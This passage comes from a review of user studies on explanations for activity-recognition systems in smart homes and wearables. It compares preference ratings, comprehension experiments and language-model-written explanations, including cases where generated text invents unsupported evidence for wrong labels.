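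The 144 participants in the 2021 study imagined that they were looking after Pat, an older person with dementia who lived elsewhere. For each activity they saw five statements in random order, one from each of the four methods and one that just repeated the label, such as "The activity is 'Bathing'". They chose an explanation over the bare label in 84.3 per cent of cases. In the 2023 version, which used two caregiving scenarios, the figure was 83 per cent.

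Four of the five statements were explanations, so random choice would have produced a figure of 80 per cent, close to the 84.3 per cent observed. The researchers' statistical test did not account for this, and simply compared 84.3 per cent with the 15.7 per cent who chose the label. If people just picked the statement they liked most, their preference for explanations was slight. The preference would be strong if they first decided whether they wanted an explanation and then looked for the best one, because the right benchmark would then be 50 per cent.

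People showed clearer preferences among the methods, choosing LIME less often than the other three, which they chose about equally often. The paper's test statistics imply that LIME got roughly 13 per cent of all choices and SHAP about 26 per cent. On that estimate, people chose the label alone slightly more often than a LIME explanation. Whether they want an explanation therefore seems to depend a good deal on which method produces it.

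Das and colleagues credit the duration information for LIME+'s lead over LIME, since the two methods otherwise present the same kind of evidence. This is plausible, because "for six minutes" sounds more like an activity than a single instant does. But LIME+ also tends to use three different sensors, whereas LIME can use the same one twice, so the more varied sentences from LIME+ may have helped too.

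### Confidence in the system

Participants also rated how far they agreed with three statements about each explanation. One was that the smart home had correctly identified Pat's activity, and participants agreed with it less for LIME and LIME+ than for SHAP or the label alone. All the labels were correct, so LIME and LIME+ had made people doubt correct predictions. When an explanation gave an odd reason, such as citing a bathroom thermostat as evidence that someone was cooking, people apparently took it as a sign of a bad prediction.

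SHAP did not do significantly better than the bare label on this question, but both SHAP and Anchors raised people's confidence in the system's ability to track Pat. All four methods scored higher than the bare label on whether the system had justified its answer, which is unsurprising because the bare label only repeats "bathing" without giving a reason.

Das and colleagues suggest that SHAP did well because 83.2 per cent of its explanations cited things that happened rather than things that didn't, compared with 65.5 per cent for Anchors. "Someone moved in the kitchen" is easier to connect with cooking than "nobody moved in the living room". This difference may be part of the reason, but the study didn't vary the two kinds of evidence separately.

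The extra confidence was justified for the activities in the survey, but may not have been for the system as a whole, which on average recognised only 67 per cent of the examples of each activity. Participants could not have known this from the eight correct labels they saw, each with good reasons. The study also did not show whether a fluent SHAP sentence would make people equally confident in a wrong label, which would be more dangerous for a carer deciding whether to call.

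The ratings are also somewhat ambiguous because each scenario began by telling participants what Pat was doing. Those who took this as fact already knew the label was right, while others may have thought the statement came from the smart home. The two groups would interpret a question about whether the system was correct differently.

One SHAP text explanation took 695 seconds to compute on a desktop computer, compared with about six seconds for LIME. Participants read the finished text without waiting for it, but a carer with an urgent question might prefer a worse explanation that arrived immediately.

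### Why the rankings differ

The three groups' results look less contradictory once the differences in what people saw are taken into account.

| | X-CHAR study | DeXAR++ study | Das and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Acceleration and other inertial signals, sound | Household states, including some from a smartwatch | Household motion, doors and temperature |
| Display | Named actions, heat maps or example traces | Sentence with a simple chart | Sentence |
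| Examples shown | Random test recordings | Correct predictions only | Correct predictions with plausible explanations only |
| Most popular | X-CHAR | Prototypes | SHAP, Anchors and LIME+, with no clear winner |
| Least popular | Grad-CAM, among raw-signal methods | Grad-CAM | LIME |

LIME came last in one study and in the middle in another, but these results don't contradict each other, because it was compared with Grad-CAM in the DeXAR studies and with SHAP and Anchors in the study by Das and colleagues. Nor do they show that people prefer SHAP to LIME and LIME to Grad-CAM. LIME explained an image network in one case and an LSTM in the other, and the sentences presenting its explanations were different. Even for the Milan home, which both groups used, the two sets of explanations were not interchangeable.

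People seem to have preferred other explanations to Grad-CAM's for different reasons in different studies. In the X-CHAR study, Grad-CAM gave people a motion or sound signal that they couldn't read. In the DeXAR studies, people could read its explanations but found the reasons less satisfying. A better display might have helped in the X-CHAR study, but the DeXAR explanations would have needed better importance scores, or perhaps a network whose feature maps kept unrelated states apart.

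SHAP's good result comes entirely from sentences about household events. If its top three inputs had been wrist gyroscope readings, the same template would have produced a sentence few carers could use.

The filters also affected the results. Das and colleagues included an activity only if all four methods had produced a plausible explanation for it, so that differences in plausibility wouldn't affect the comparison. This was reasonable, but it helped LIME most, since more than a third of its explanations had failed the check. In a working system, people would see the failures as well and would probably like LIME even less. SHAP users would also see some implausible explanations, about one in 12 by this measure, and the study can't show how much those would reduce their confidence.

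The DeXAR++ software dropped groups of windows with too few confident predictions, and the survey then left out any wrong labels that remained. This filtering probably raised the ratings of all three methods. It also removed the cases where an explanation is most needed.

### Who ran the studies and who answered

All three groups tested systems they had built themselves. This matters most for X-CHAR, because the team invented it and it won. To include DeXAR, the team had to apply it to data it wasn't designed for and choose the threshold below which it leaves out an action. One of the two DeXAR explanations they print is missing a key action because its score fell below the threshold, which DeXAR's inventors might have set differently.

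The problem is milder in the other two cases. Das and colleagues invented LIME+ but recommended SHAP, which other researchers had developed. Arrotta and colleagues adapted the prototype method for household data but didn't invent it, and the people who rated the explanations didn't know which method had produced each one. However, Arrotta and colleagues wrote both the rules behind the common-sense score and the software that worded the explanations, so both may reflect the same ideas about what a good reason is.

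The surveys were meant for ordinary users, but the participants were not typical of the people who would use these systems. In the DeXAR++ study, 74 per cent had a university degree and only 13 per cent were in the oldest group, aged about 50 and over. In the X-CHAR study, 40 of the 75 participants gave no background information, and 31 of the other 35 had a degree. Older people who live with the sensors, like those van Leersum interviewed, are largely missing, as are clinicians, whom Arrotta and colleagues planned to include in later work.

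Participants in these studies also had no real relative to worry about. Someone who spends a few seconds comparing sentences about Pat may favour the one that sounds most complete, but a daughter who gets three alerts a day might soon prefer the label alone. Das and colleagues acknowledge that people could come to find explanations boring, distracting or annoying, and that their study can't show long-term effects.

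No direct replication of these studies seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the closest recent work addresses new questions. Fiori and colleagues (2025) studied the use of language models for explainable activity recognition in smart homes. They call the results promising but warn that people may rely too much on the explanations. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through personal contacts ranked three options for each of six smart-environment scenes: a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation describing what would have changed the outcome, and no explanation. Including "none" is welcome, and with only two explanations to choose from instead, it had a fairer chance than the bare label did in the study by Das and colleagues. But the researchers told participants before each scene that every explanation was factually correct, so the study can't show how people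 react to wrong ones.

A proper replication would show the same people SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations of one model, in the same format, and include wrong predictions as often as the model makes them. Even that would measure only what people like. None of the three groups asked participants to predict the model's next label or pick out its mistakes, and how well they did might not have matched their preferences. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) measured both preference and performance in a different task with 30 people. Participants liked explanations in words best but made more mistakes in a row with them than with decision trees, and those who favoured feature-importance maps did not perform best with them.

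## Comprehension experiments: what people can do with an explanation

None of the preference studies tested whether people had learned anything from the explanations they liked. A comprehension experiment gives participants a task with a right answer, such as predicting what the model will do next, so someone who finds a heat map convincing but can't use it gets a low score.

### What the tasks measure

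Researchers use four main kinds of task to test how well people understand explanations. People can sometimes do well at each without understanding the model.

| Task | Example for a wearable sensor | How someone could succeed without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What label will the model give this new window? | Recognise the activity, if the model is usually right |
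| Notice mistakes | Is the label "climbing stairs" wrong here? | Know what the wearer was really doing |
| Identify what the model relies on | Would slower steps change the label? | Guess what a sensible model would use |
| Make a better decision | Should the carer phone? | Follow the label without reading the explanation |

Researchers call the prediction task forward simulation and score it as

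$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g_i = f(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the person's guess for case $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's output, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The right answer is what the model says, even if the model is wrong. If a model labels 93 of 100 windows correctly, a person who ignores the explanation and names the true activity every time scores 93 per cent. A good test therefore includes plenty of the model's errors or uses data that people can't interpret by themselves.

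Any of these tasks can show that people have misunderstood an explanation they think they understand, which a rating can't do. A sensible-sounding reason for a wrong label would probably raise satisfaction scores, but it would lower scores on a test of whether people notice the model's mistakes. Asking people what the model relies on can reveal that their theory is plausible but false, and a decision task shows whether the explanation changes what they do.

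*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by whether people followed the model, because critics consider self-report scales unreliable and easy to misread. Compared with no explanation, only counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance, and only when participants could see all the relevant features. Relying more on the model is an improvement only when the model is right.

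### Heat maps on photographs

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave 64 people an early version of the prediction task, using a network that detected cats or horses in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's results, then guessed whether the network would detect the animal. Half of the participants also saw a heat map next to each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The new photographs had no heat maps, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

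Participants who saw heat maps guessed correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but over 14 photographs it was less than one extra correct answer per person.

Participants were particularly bad at predicting the network's mistakes. Across the conditions with and without heat maps, they correctly predicted the result for 79.4 per cent of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of the animals it missed. They expected the network to succeed on 67.3 per cent of the photographs, but it succeeded on only 42.9 per cent of those the researchers had chosen. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the breakdown by type of error is tentative because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs.

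The heat maps did change what people noticed. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 83.9 per cent of the features mentioned by people with heat maps, compared with 54.6 per cent for people without them. But knowing that legs matter doesn't tell people how much they will matter in the next picture. A heat map also can't show a property of the whole image, such as its contrast, much as a time map can't show the pace of a run. All the participants had a technical background, so lay people may do worse.

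Later image experiments haven't shown that more faithful heat maps reliably help people more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between heat maps' faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict the model's output, and on some datasets more faithful maps were associated with worse predictions. Kares and colleagues compared three heat-map methods and found that the best one depended on whether they used ratings, human tasks or computational tests. However, Morrison and colleagues found that deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds.

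Photographs are an awkward test of an explanation because people can recognise what is in them without help. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants often succeeded even though the heat map highlighted the wrong place.

### Heat maps on an unfamiliar signal

Baer and colleagues designed their own experiment to remove this advantage. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The four groups in their participant table add up to 134 people without a technical background and 66 with one, although the table's total row swaps the two figures.

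Each participant saw a series of randomly wandering lines, each 200 time points long. The researchers had added a peak lasting 30 time points to each line in class A and a valley of the same length to each line in class B. The random movement produced other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heat map to tell which one determined the class. There was no trained model. The supposed AI always gave the true class, so the researchers knew exactly where a correct heat map should highlight.

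They then moved the highlighted stretch sideways so that it overlapped the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each participant saw maps of only one kind. They guessed the class of 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each guess, then guessed 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy without feedback | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
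| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Compared with perfect maps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70 per cent overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent. These effects are fairly large, at 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but this result was inconclusive because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.

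Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold, because accuracy hardly fell between 70 and 55 per cent overlap. But accuracy at 70 per cent overlap was already within five points of guessing, so a steady decline would also have levelled off at about that point.

A small shift caused this damage. At 70 per cent overlap, the highlight had moved by nine of the 200 time points, equivalent to about 0.12 seconds in a 2.56-second activity window. The bands in the earlier Grad-CAM example were 0.64 seconds wide. The comparison is loose, because a wide band usually covers the right moment as well as the moments around it, but it suggests that small timing errors could matter to readers.

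Even perfect maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the AI's rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern, so these 11 had either learned to use the map without working out the rule or couldn't put it into words. Across all four groups, a total of 23 participants wrote only about the highlighted areas and didn't mention the shape of the line.

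This result supports the argument that a heat map shows where to look but not which pattern matters. The rule was simple, the map was perfect and participants had 20 practice trials with feedback, yet only about a quarter could say that peaks and valleys mattered. But moving the highlight lowered people's scores, so at least some of them were getting useful information from it. Because every group had a heat map, the results can't show whether a poor map is worse than none.

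Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. With perfect maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40 per cent when the maps had 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent when they had 55 per cent, although both groups scored close to chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43) and were mostly unrelated to it otherwise. A carer's feeling of understanding is therefore least informative when the heat map is poor, and the carer can't check whether the map is faithful.

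This is the strongest evidence so far on whether people can learn from a heat map over a line. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and varied only the position of the highlight. They did not compare people with and without technical backgrounds, but anyone could do so using the data they published.

### Technical background

*TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) did make that comparison, with 80 people who had a computer science background and 80 who didn't. Participants saw a model's forecast of monthly sales, based on the previous 12 months. They answered questions such as whether the forecast would rise, stay stable or fall if sales in a particular month had been higher. Half of each group also saw charts of how much earlier months, or averages over several months, had contributed to the forecast. A version of LIME adapted for time series calculated these contributions.

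People without a computer science background scored significantly higher when they received explanations (p = 0.021), but explanations made no detectable difference for people with one (p = 0.958). Ma and colleagues don't report average scores, but their test statistics allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. In the group without computer science training, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In the other group, the figure is about 50 per cent.

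This is direct evidence that attribution scores can help people without technical training, and evidence against the more pessimistic theoretical arguments. It is less clear that the explanations helped them more than they helped computer scientists. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the groups differ, and a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference.

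The charts may not fully explain the improvement either. After a mistake, people in the explanation groups read a short text on how to interpret the scores, including the rule that increasing the value for a month with a positive contribution raises the forecast. They could have learned the rule from the text and hardly used the chart. Participants without computer science training also spent longer on the study when they had explanations, averaging 21.4 minutes instead of 16.8.

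The rule works for this method because the scores are the slopes of a straight-line model fitted around the forecast. A carer who learned the rule from this method could misread SHAP scores, because a positive SHAP score doesn't mean that increasing that input would raise the output.

Here too, how people felt about AI did not match how well they performed. Nearly half of those given explanations said these had increased their confidence in AI systems. The share was similar for people with and without computer science training, but only those without it did measurably better.

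*XAI for Time Series Classification*, a University of Bergen study by Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, tested explanations based on examples instead of scores. It describes its 65 volunteers as non-experts, but all were informatics researchers or students on an informatics course. The volunteers learned about networks that sorted 24-hour records into two classes, such as weekday and weekend pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown. One group saw only prototypes, or typical records. A second also saw counterfactuals with the opposite label, and a third could also change individual points and see the effect on the model's label and confidence.

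Participants then predicted the label for ten new records per dataset and were right 66.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, but the study had no comparison group without examples. Those who saw only prototypes scored 70.2 per cent, those who also saw counterfactuals 65.9 per cent, and those who could change the data 64.0 per cent. With roughly 16 to 24 people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra information helped.

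Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who experimented with the data may have found exceptions to a useful rule of thumb and abandoned it. All three groups also spent around 16 minutes, although exploring a model properly should take longer than looking at examples.

The dataset made more difference than the explanation. Average accuracy was 79.0 per cent for the pedestrian counts, where some participants had noticed that a sharp dip at the start usually indicated one class, but 58.4 per cent for power demand at a car-charging station. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) found a similar dependence on the dataset with tabular data. When they could see explanations, people who reasoned from feature attributions predicted the model's output correctly 75.5 per cent of the time on wine data and 49.4 per cent on mushroom data. An activity that produces one obvious pattern, such as the jolt of a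 fall, may therefore be much easier to explain than one that doesn't, such as tidying a room.

SHAP has had a less demanding test. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), 60 people looked at sales forecasts with a SHAP chart, a LIME chart or no explanation. People with SHAP said it helped them understand the prediction in 82 of 200 cases, and people with LIME said the same in 86. Those with no explanation said they understood the prediction in 7 of 200.

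This apparently large benefit is uncertain because the groups answered different questions and nobody had to demonstrate any understanding. Even by their own account, participants found SHAP unhelpful in most cases. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics reported more understanding of LIME than other participants did, but not of SHAP. With only 20 people per group, neither result is secure. The researchers had rejected a prediction task because a forecast can be any number. Ma and colleagues later avoided this problem by asking only about the forecast's direction.

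Some lay people may have trouble reading a graph of sensor data before they get to the explanation. *INSIGHTS* (2026), which tested summaries of time-series models, recruited students of technical subjects but still began by explaining how to read the graph and asking a question to check that they could. A family carer would probably need at least as much help to read a graph with six channels of motion data.

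### Operators, therapists and clinicians

People who know the activity well can perform a task without using the explanation. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered a model's forecast and asked 14 control-room operators in mining and paper pulp production to predict it from displays showing which sensors and moments had mattered.

Only four of the 13 operators with reported results relied on these displays. The others used sensor readings to predict where the process was heading, as they would at work. The four had already shown a better grasp of the displays while thinking aloud. Operators who knew less about AI had significant gaps in their understanding of "feature importance", despite their experience with the plant.

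A physiotherapist might similarly judge a patient's gait from video and ignore the heat map. The clinical decision could be good, but it would not show that the physiotherapist understood the model. To distinguish good decisions from understanding of the model, Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the test between correct and incorrect predictions.

In the experiment closest to activity recognition, Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess the quality of stroke survivors' movements with help from an AI model. Each participant used two kinds of explanation, one that highlighted the most important features of the movement and one that also gave counterfactuals. Both kinds helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, both groups followed it too often, though less so with counterfactuals, and the laypeople's performance suffered more. With only 17 participants,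 the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results suggest that knowing how people should move makes someone somewhat less likely to be misled by a wrong label.

The form of the data may also have helped. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, 2020) describes a related system that gave therapists measurements of movement, images of important moments and the paths of the joints. It assessed range of motion, smoothness and compensation (using another part of the body to make up for a weak one), all of which a therapist can check against the patient's movements. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) point out that researchers know less about how to introduce such systems to people without technical backgrounds.

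Clinicians in other fields have responded well to attribution scores. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules for a model that used patient records to predict clinical deterioration, and reports that clinicians understood all three. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular professionals thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview. Eight of them wanted to combine it with other explanations, such as counterfactuals for predictions that seemed uncertain. These findings suggest that SHAP can suit some people without machine-learning training. But unlike raw motion data, medical records contain quantities that clinicians use every day.

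Much of the clinical evidence is still opinion. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust in the prediction, but the survey only asked how much they agreed with five statements. Samdani and colleagues found that researchers using wearable sensors to assess fall risk usually provided explanations without evaluating them.

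### People who wear the sensors

Wearers can often judge a prediction without a heat map. In *Wearing Trust* (2026), older adults used bodily experience as evidence when deciding whether to rely on a health wearable. A carer in another town doesn't have this evidence, so we may learn little from a study of wearers about how well carers can judge predictions.

A user's experience is not always an independent check on a prediction. *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2026) draws on 14 interviews with users of menstrual-tracking apps that predict moods and symptoms. Many intuitively understood how the predictions worked and how they improved with more data, even though the apps explained little. But one participant didn't know how their own data or actions affected the predictions. The researchers also found that users' experiences had become entangled with the predictions. A person who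 expects a bad mood because the app predicted one may then treat the mood as proof that the app was right.

Timing could matter for a similar reason. *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (2026) points out that when a fitness tracker offers feedback automatically, users see the AI's interpretation before they have thought about the exercise themselves. As a simple precaution, an experiment could ask people what they think happened before it shows them the label, which would also reveal the alternative they had in mind.

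Field studies of wearers rarely include a task with a right answer. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people used a wearable with a language-model guide for four days. Their average survey score for understanding health data rose by 0.55 points. They may have understood more, but testing what they could correctly infer from their data would give better evidence.

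The people who most need support may also be the hardest to test. *From Dyad to Triad* (2026) reports that AI designers leave out untrained family caregivers and stroke survivors with cognitive impairments or aphasia, a language disorder that affects about 30 per cent of stroke patients. People need fluent language and some idea of how an algorithm works to say whether they prefer a contrastive or a counterfactual explanation, or to write down a model's rule, as participants did in the peaks-and-valleys experiment. The control-room operators could point to their prediction on the sheet of paper, and a similar method might let people with aphasia take part.

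### How far the results apply to wearable heat maps

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether lay people can use SHAP or Grad-CAM maps of raw wearable data to predict an activity label or catch a wrong one. Other explanations of time series have the same gap. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactual methods, found that most research had focused on algorithms and that user studies were still needed.

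The peaks-and-valleys experiment is probably the best substitute for a test of Grad-CAM, because its explanations also highlight a stretch of time without showing what the model detected there. Real wearable data would be harder in most respects, because it has several channels instead of one line, more than two possible labels, and patterns such as footfalls that recur throughout the window. But the labels would mean something to people, who know that walking has a rhythm and that a fall is sudden. A video beside the trace would help them use that knowledge. Without such help, lay people would probably do no better with a Grad-CAM map of gyroscope data than these participants did with a single line.

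In the sales-forecasting experiment, people without computer science training did better with attribution scores and short corrections, which gives some reason for optimism about SHAP. However, they were working with named months and a quantity they understood, so the result is more relevant to SHAP scores for household events, or for a feature such as steps per minute, than to scores for hundreds of accelerometer readings.

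## Studies of explanations rewritten as text or pictures

Several recent studies focus on how an explanation is presented, and most of them use a language model to write it. Readers like these explanations much better than fixed templates. It is less clear that they learn more from them, because some of the added text comes from the language model's general knowledge rather than the sensor data.

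### From sensor events to a paragraph

LLMExplainer, one of two systems in the 2025 smart-home study by Fiori and colleagues, adds a language model to the end of an existing system. In their tests, that system was DeXAR with its prototype method. A household state's whole row in DeXAR's picture counts as important if any cell in it scores above a threshold. LLMExplainer then sends GPT-4o the predicted activity and a list of the important states with their start and end times. GPT-4o's instructions are to write an explanation that non-experts can understand, leave out sensor types and clock times, and add no inferences that the data don't directly support.

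One example is a 16-second window labelled "preparing hot meal". The list has three states: the stove was on throughout, someone was in the kitchen throughout, and a smartwatch detected hand movements for four seconds and later for six. The language model receives this list without the scores, so its input doesn't show whether the stove mattered ten times as much as the hand movements or about the same. The input also doesn't show which part of a row mattered, because one high-scoring cell adds every interval in that row. The list omits states below the threshold, including any that might have made a reader doubt the label.

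DeXAR's own template sentences lose much of the same information, but they add less. For a window labelled "eating", the template mentioned repeated hand gestures, a dining-room chair and the dining room. LLMExplainer's text described the person as "likely using their hands to handle food". The smartwatch data only distinguished moving hands from still ones, so the mention of food came from the label. In another example, the printed list contains only the stove and the kitchen, but the text begins with six seconds of hand movement. The list and the text are in separate figures that may not belong together, but a carer who saw only the text could not check whether it matched the list.

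### When the language model also chooses the label

The second system, LLMe2e, gives the language model every state in the window, a list of possible activities and a description of the home. The model reasons step by step, picks an activity and explains its choice. The system needs no training data. On the MARBLE dataset, it scored an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for DeXAR. On the harder of the two homes in the UCI ADL dataset, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.72 for DeXAR.

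LLMExplainer describes events that mattered to a separate, trained network. LLMe2e has no attribution step, so there are no importance scores to compare its text with. Fiori and colleagues think LLMe2e's explanations could be more accurate because the model has all the data and makes the classification itself. That is possible, but the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. Researchers could test this by deleting the events it cites and checking whether the label changes, but the study doesn't include this test.

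The model's general knowledge can also cause errors. In a six-minute window from the Milan home, where most of the sensors detect only motion, it treated movement near the fridge and stove as strong evidence of a kitchen activity, but the resident was working. LLMe2e is also expensive to run continuously. At the study's prices, processing overlapping 16-second windows would cost about $230 a day, although a system that wrote explanations only on request would need far fewer calls.

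### What 247 people rated

Fiori and colleagues recruited 366 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 247 after using attention questions to remove bots and careless answers. Of these, 123 rated explanations for MARBLE and 124 for the harder UCI ADL home. For each activity, participants saw one correctly labelled window with explanations from DeXAR, LLMExplainer and LLMe2e, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. LLMExplainer got the highest ratings on both datasets. LLMe2e was close behind and DeXAR came last.

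The comparison between LLMExplainer and DeXAR is the most informative because both described the same important events for the same prediction. It is good evidence that wording alone affects how much people like an explanation. It is less clear which aspect of the wording they liked, because LLMExplainer's text was longer, connected each event to the activity and read more naturally. DeXAR's templates could be clumsy (one describes a person "being sitted"), so better-edited templates might have narrowed the difference.

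The surveys also had some of the same limits as the earlier preference studies. Only 4 per cent of participants were over 50, and 82 per cent had a bachelor's degree. More importantly, every label was correct, and participants never had to decide whether to believe one.

### Convincing reasons for wrong labels

Fiori and colleagues print three examples of what happened when DeXAR was wrong:

| Real activity | DeXAR's label | Evidence in DeXAR's sentence | What LLMExplainer added |
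|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | Taking medicines | Hand gestures, dining room | The person was probably handling something like a medicine bottle or a pill |
| Eating | Clearing the table | Hand gestures, dining-room chair, dining room | The person was clearing the table while seated |
| Preparing a hot meal | Taking medicines | Living-room couch, television on | The television suggested a relaxed setting in which someone might take medicines |

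DeXAR's sentence for the first window gives an attentive reader a reason to doubt the label, since hand gestures in a dining room are weak evidence of taking medicine. LLMExplainer's explanation adds an imaginary pill bottle and says the evidence "strongly supports" the label. A daughter checking whether her father had taken his tablets could be reassured when he had only been watching television. Such errors aren't rare. DeXAR's F1 score for taking medicines on MARBLE was 0.43, its second lowest for any activity.

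LLMExplainer is poorly suited to catching these mistakes because it is given the label as a fact to justify. LLMe2e, which assigns the label itself, labelled the three windows "preparing cold meal", "eating" and "watching TV", one of which was correct. Fiori and colleagues found that LLMe2e's explanations were shorter and looked less convincing when its labels were wrong.

This makes over-reliance a serious concern, but the study didn't measure it. The researchers selected the examples, and none of the 247 participants rated an explanation of a wrong label. To test for over-reliance directly, researchers could give one group the template sentences and another the rewritten ones, make some of the labels wrong, and count how many wrong labels each group accepts.

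Fiori and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is stricter instructions, but the prompt already banned unsupported inferences when the pill bottle appeared. They also suggest removing windows in which someone is moving between activities, or having a second language model check each reason against the data. Another option is to give LLMExplainer the whole window so that it can make its own prediction. If the two predictions disagreed, the system could warn the carer that the prediction was uncertain. These warnings would also cast doubt on some correct predictions, because LLMe2e was even worse than DeXAR at recognising medicine-taking, with an F1 score of 0.29.

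### How an importance score became a movement

Unlike household events, readings from a phone don't already have names. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, used the nine-channel version of the UCI smartphone data. A recurrent network classified the windows with an accuracy of 0.905. The attributions came from Temporal Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that scores each reading using only the data up to that moment. Software sorted the scores into strong, moderate and negligible, and Llama 3 wrote the explanation.

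For one window labelled "standing", the process went like this:

| Stage | Content | Dropped or added |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor window | 1,152 readings | |
| Attribution | 1,152 importance scores | The scores no longer show what the readings were |
| Filtering | 9.28 for vertical and 2.77 for sideways total acceleration, both at the first reading | All the weaker scores drop out |
| Prompt | These two scores, the label and the directions of the phone's axes | Background about the phone comes in |
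| Sentence | "Strong upward acceleration" at the start indicated standing | A movement appears that nobody measured |

The last step wrongly treats an importance score as a sensor reading. Someone standing still isn't accelerating upwards. The vertical channel reads about 1 g because total acceleration includes gravity. The number 9.28 may have contributed to the error because it is close to the value of gravity in metres per second squared, about 9.8.

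The emphasis on the first reading may be misleading. That reading already shows how the phone is tilted, and later ones mostly repeat this information. A method that scores readings in order could therefore attribute most of the importance to the first, even if any other reading would have identified the posture equally well.

A score can also lose its minus sign in the final prompt. In an example from an artificial dataset, −2.59 becomes 2.59, so evidence against the label looks like evidence for it. Pourghasem notes that the generated text said little about the difference between positive and negative scores, and proposes better instructions. Better instructions wouldn't be enough here, because the language model never received the minus sign.

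Pourghasem stopped the model from inventing movements by telling it not to infer sensor magnitudes or human motion. The explanations were then faithful to the scores, but they showed only which channel mattered and when, which a heat map already shows. Adding the sensor readings to the prompt made the explanations generic and repetitive.

Ordinary software was also better than Llama at choosing the important scores. When Llama received all 240 scores from artificial examples in which nothing stood out, it often listed some readings as important anyway. Pourghasem rated the faithfulness of these explanations at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 5 when Llama received a pre-filtered list.

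### Experts and non-experts in the Leiden study

Twelve people rated explanations of the smartphone data. Three said they were familiar with explainable AI and were counted as experts, and the other nine were counted as non-experts. Each person saw 12 windows, each with plots of the signal and the attribution scores, a template explanation, and an explanation written by the language model. The templates listed the most important channels and time steps and whether each had a positive or negative influence.

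Non-experts and experts both preferred the language model's text in 77.8 per cent of responses. Non-experts preferred the template in 11 per cent and experts in 6 per cent. In the remaining responses, they had no preference.

Non-experts also rated the language model's text as more faithful than the template's, even though the template copied the scores directly and couldn't misreport them. The plots showed the important readings, so participants could have checked the text against them. Pourghasem suspects that clearer writing raised people's ratings of everything else. This result illustrates why human ratings are a poor test of faithfulness. The evidence is thin, because the 108 non-expert responses came from only nine people and the significance test treated the responses as independent.

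Non-experts found text and plots together most helpful in 68 per cent of cases, text alone in 18 per cent and plots alone in 10 per cent. One expert had trouble reading some of the plots because of colour blindness, which is a good reason to provide text regardless of users' training. The study measured only what people said they found helpful, not whether the text helped them predict a label or notice an error.

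### Text trained on attribution scores

*TRACE-TS* uses attribution to create training text for a language model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients identify the sensor readings that influenced an activity classifier's predictions. A large language model then writes a chain of observations, inferences and a conclusion, with each later step naming the earlier ones it depends on. A smaller model learns to produce this kind of text, along with an activity label, from the sensor data. Once trained, the smaller model doesn't use the classifier or its attribution scores, so its text accompanies its own prediction and doesn't explain the classifier's.

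Like Llama in the Leiden study, the teacher receives no sensor readings. The printed prompt contains the activity label and each region's sensor, time span and importance. The teacher must still describe what the signal did, such as a sharp peak followed by a return to baseline, without inventing anything, so it can only guess the pattern from the label and its general knowledge. The smaller model does receive the real signal and may learn to use these descriptions where they fit, but some of the descriptions it learned from may be wrong.

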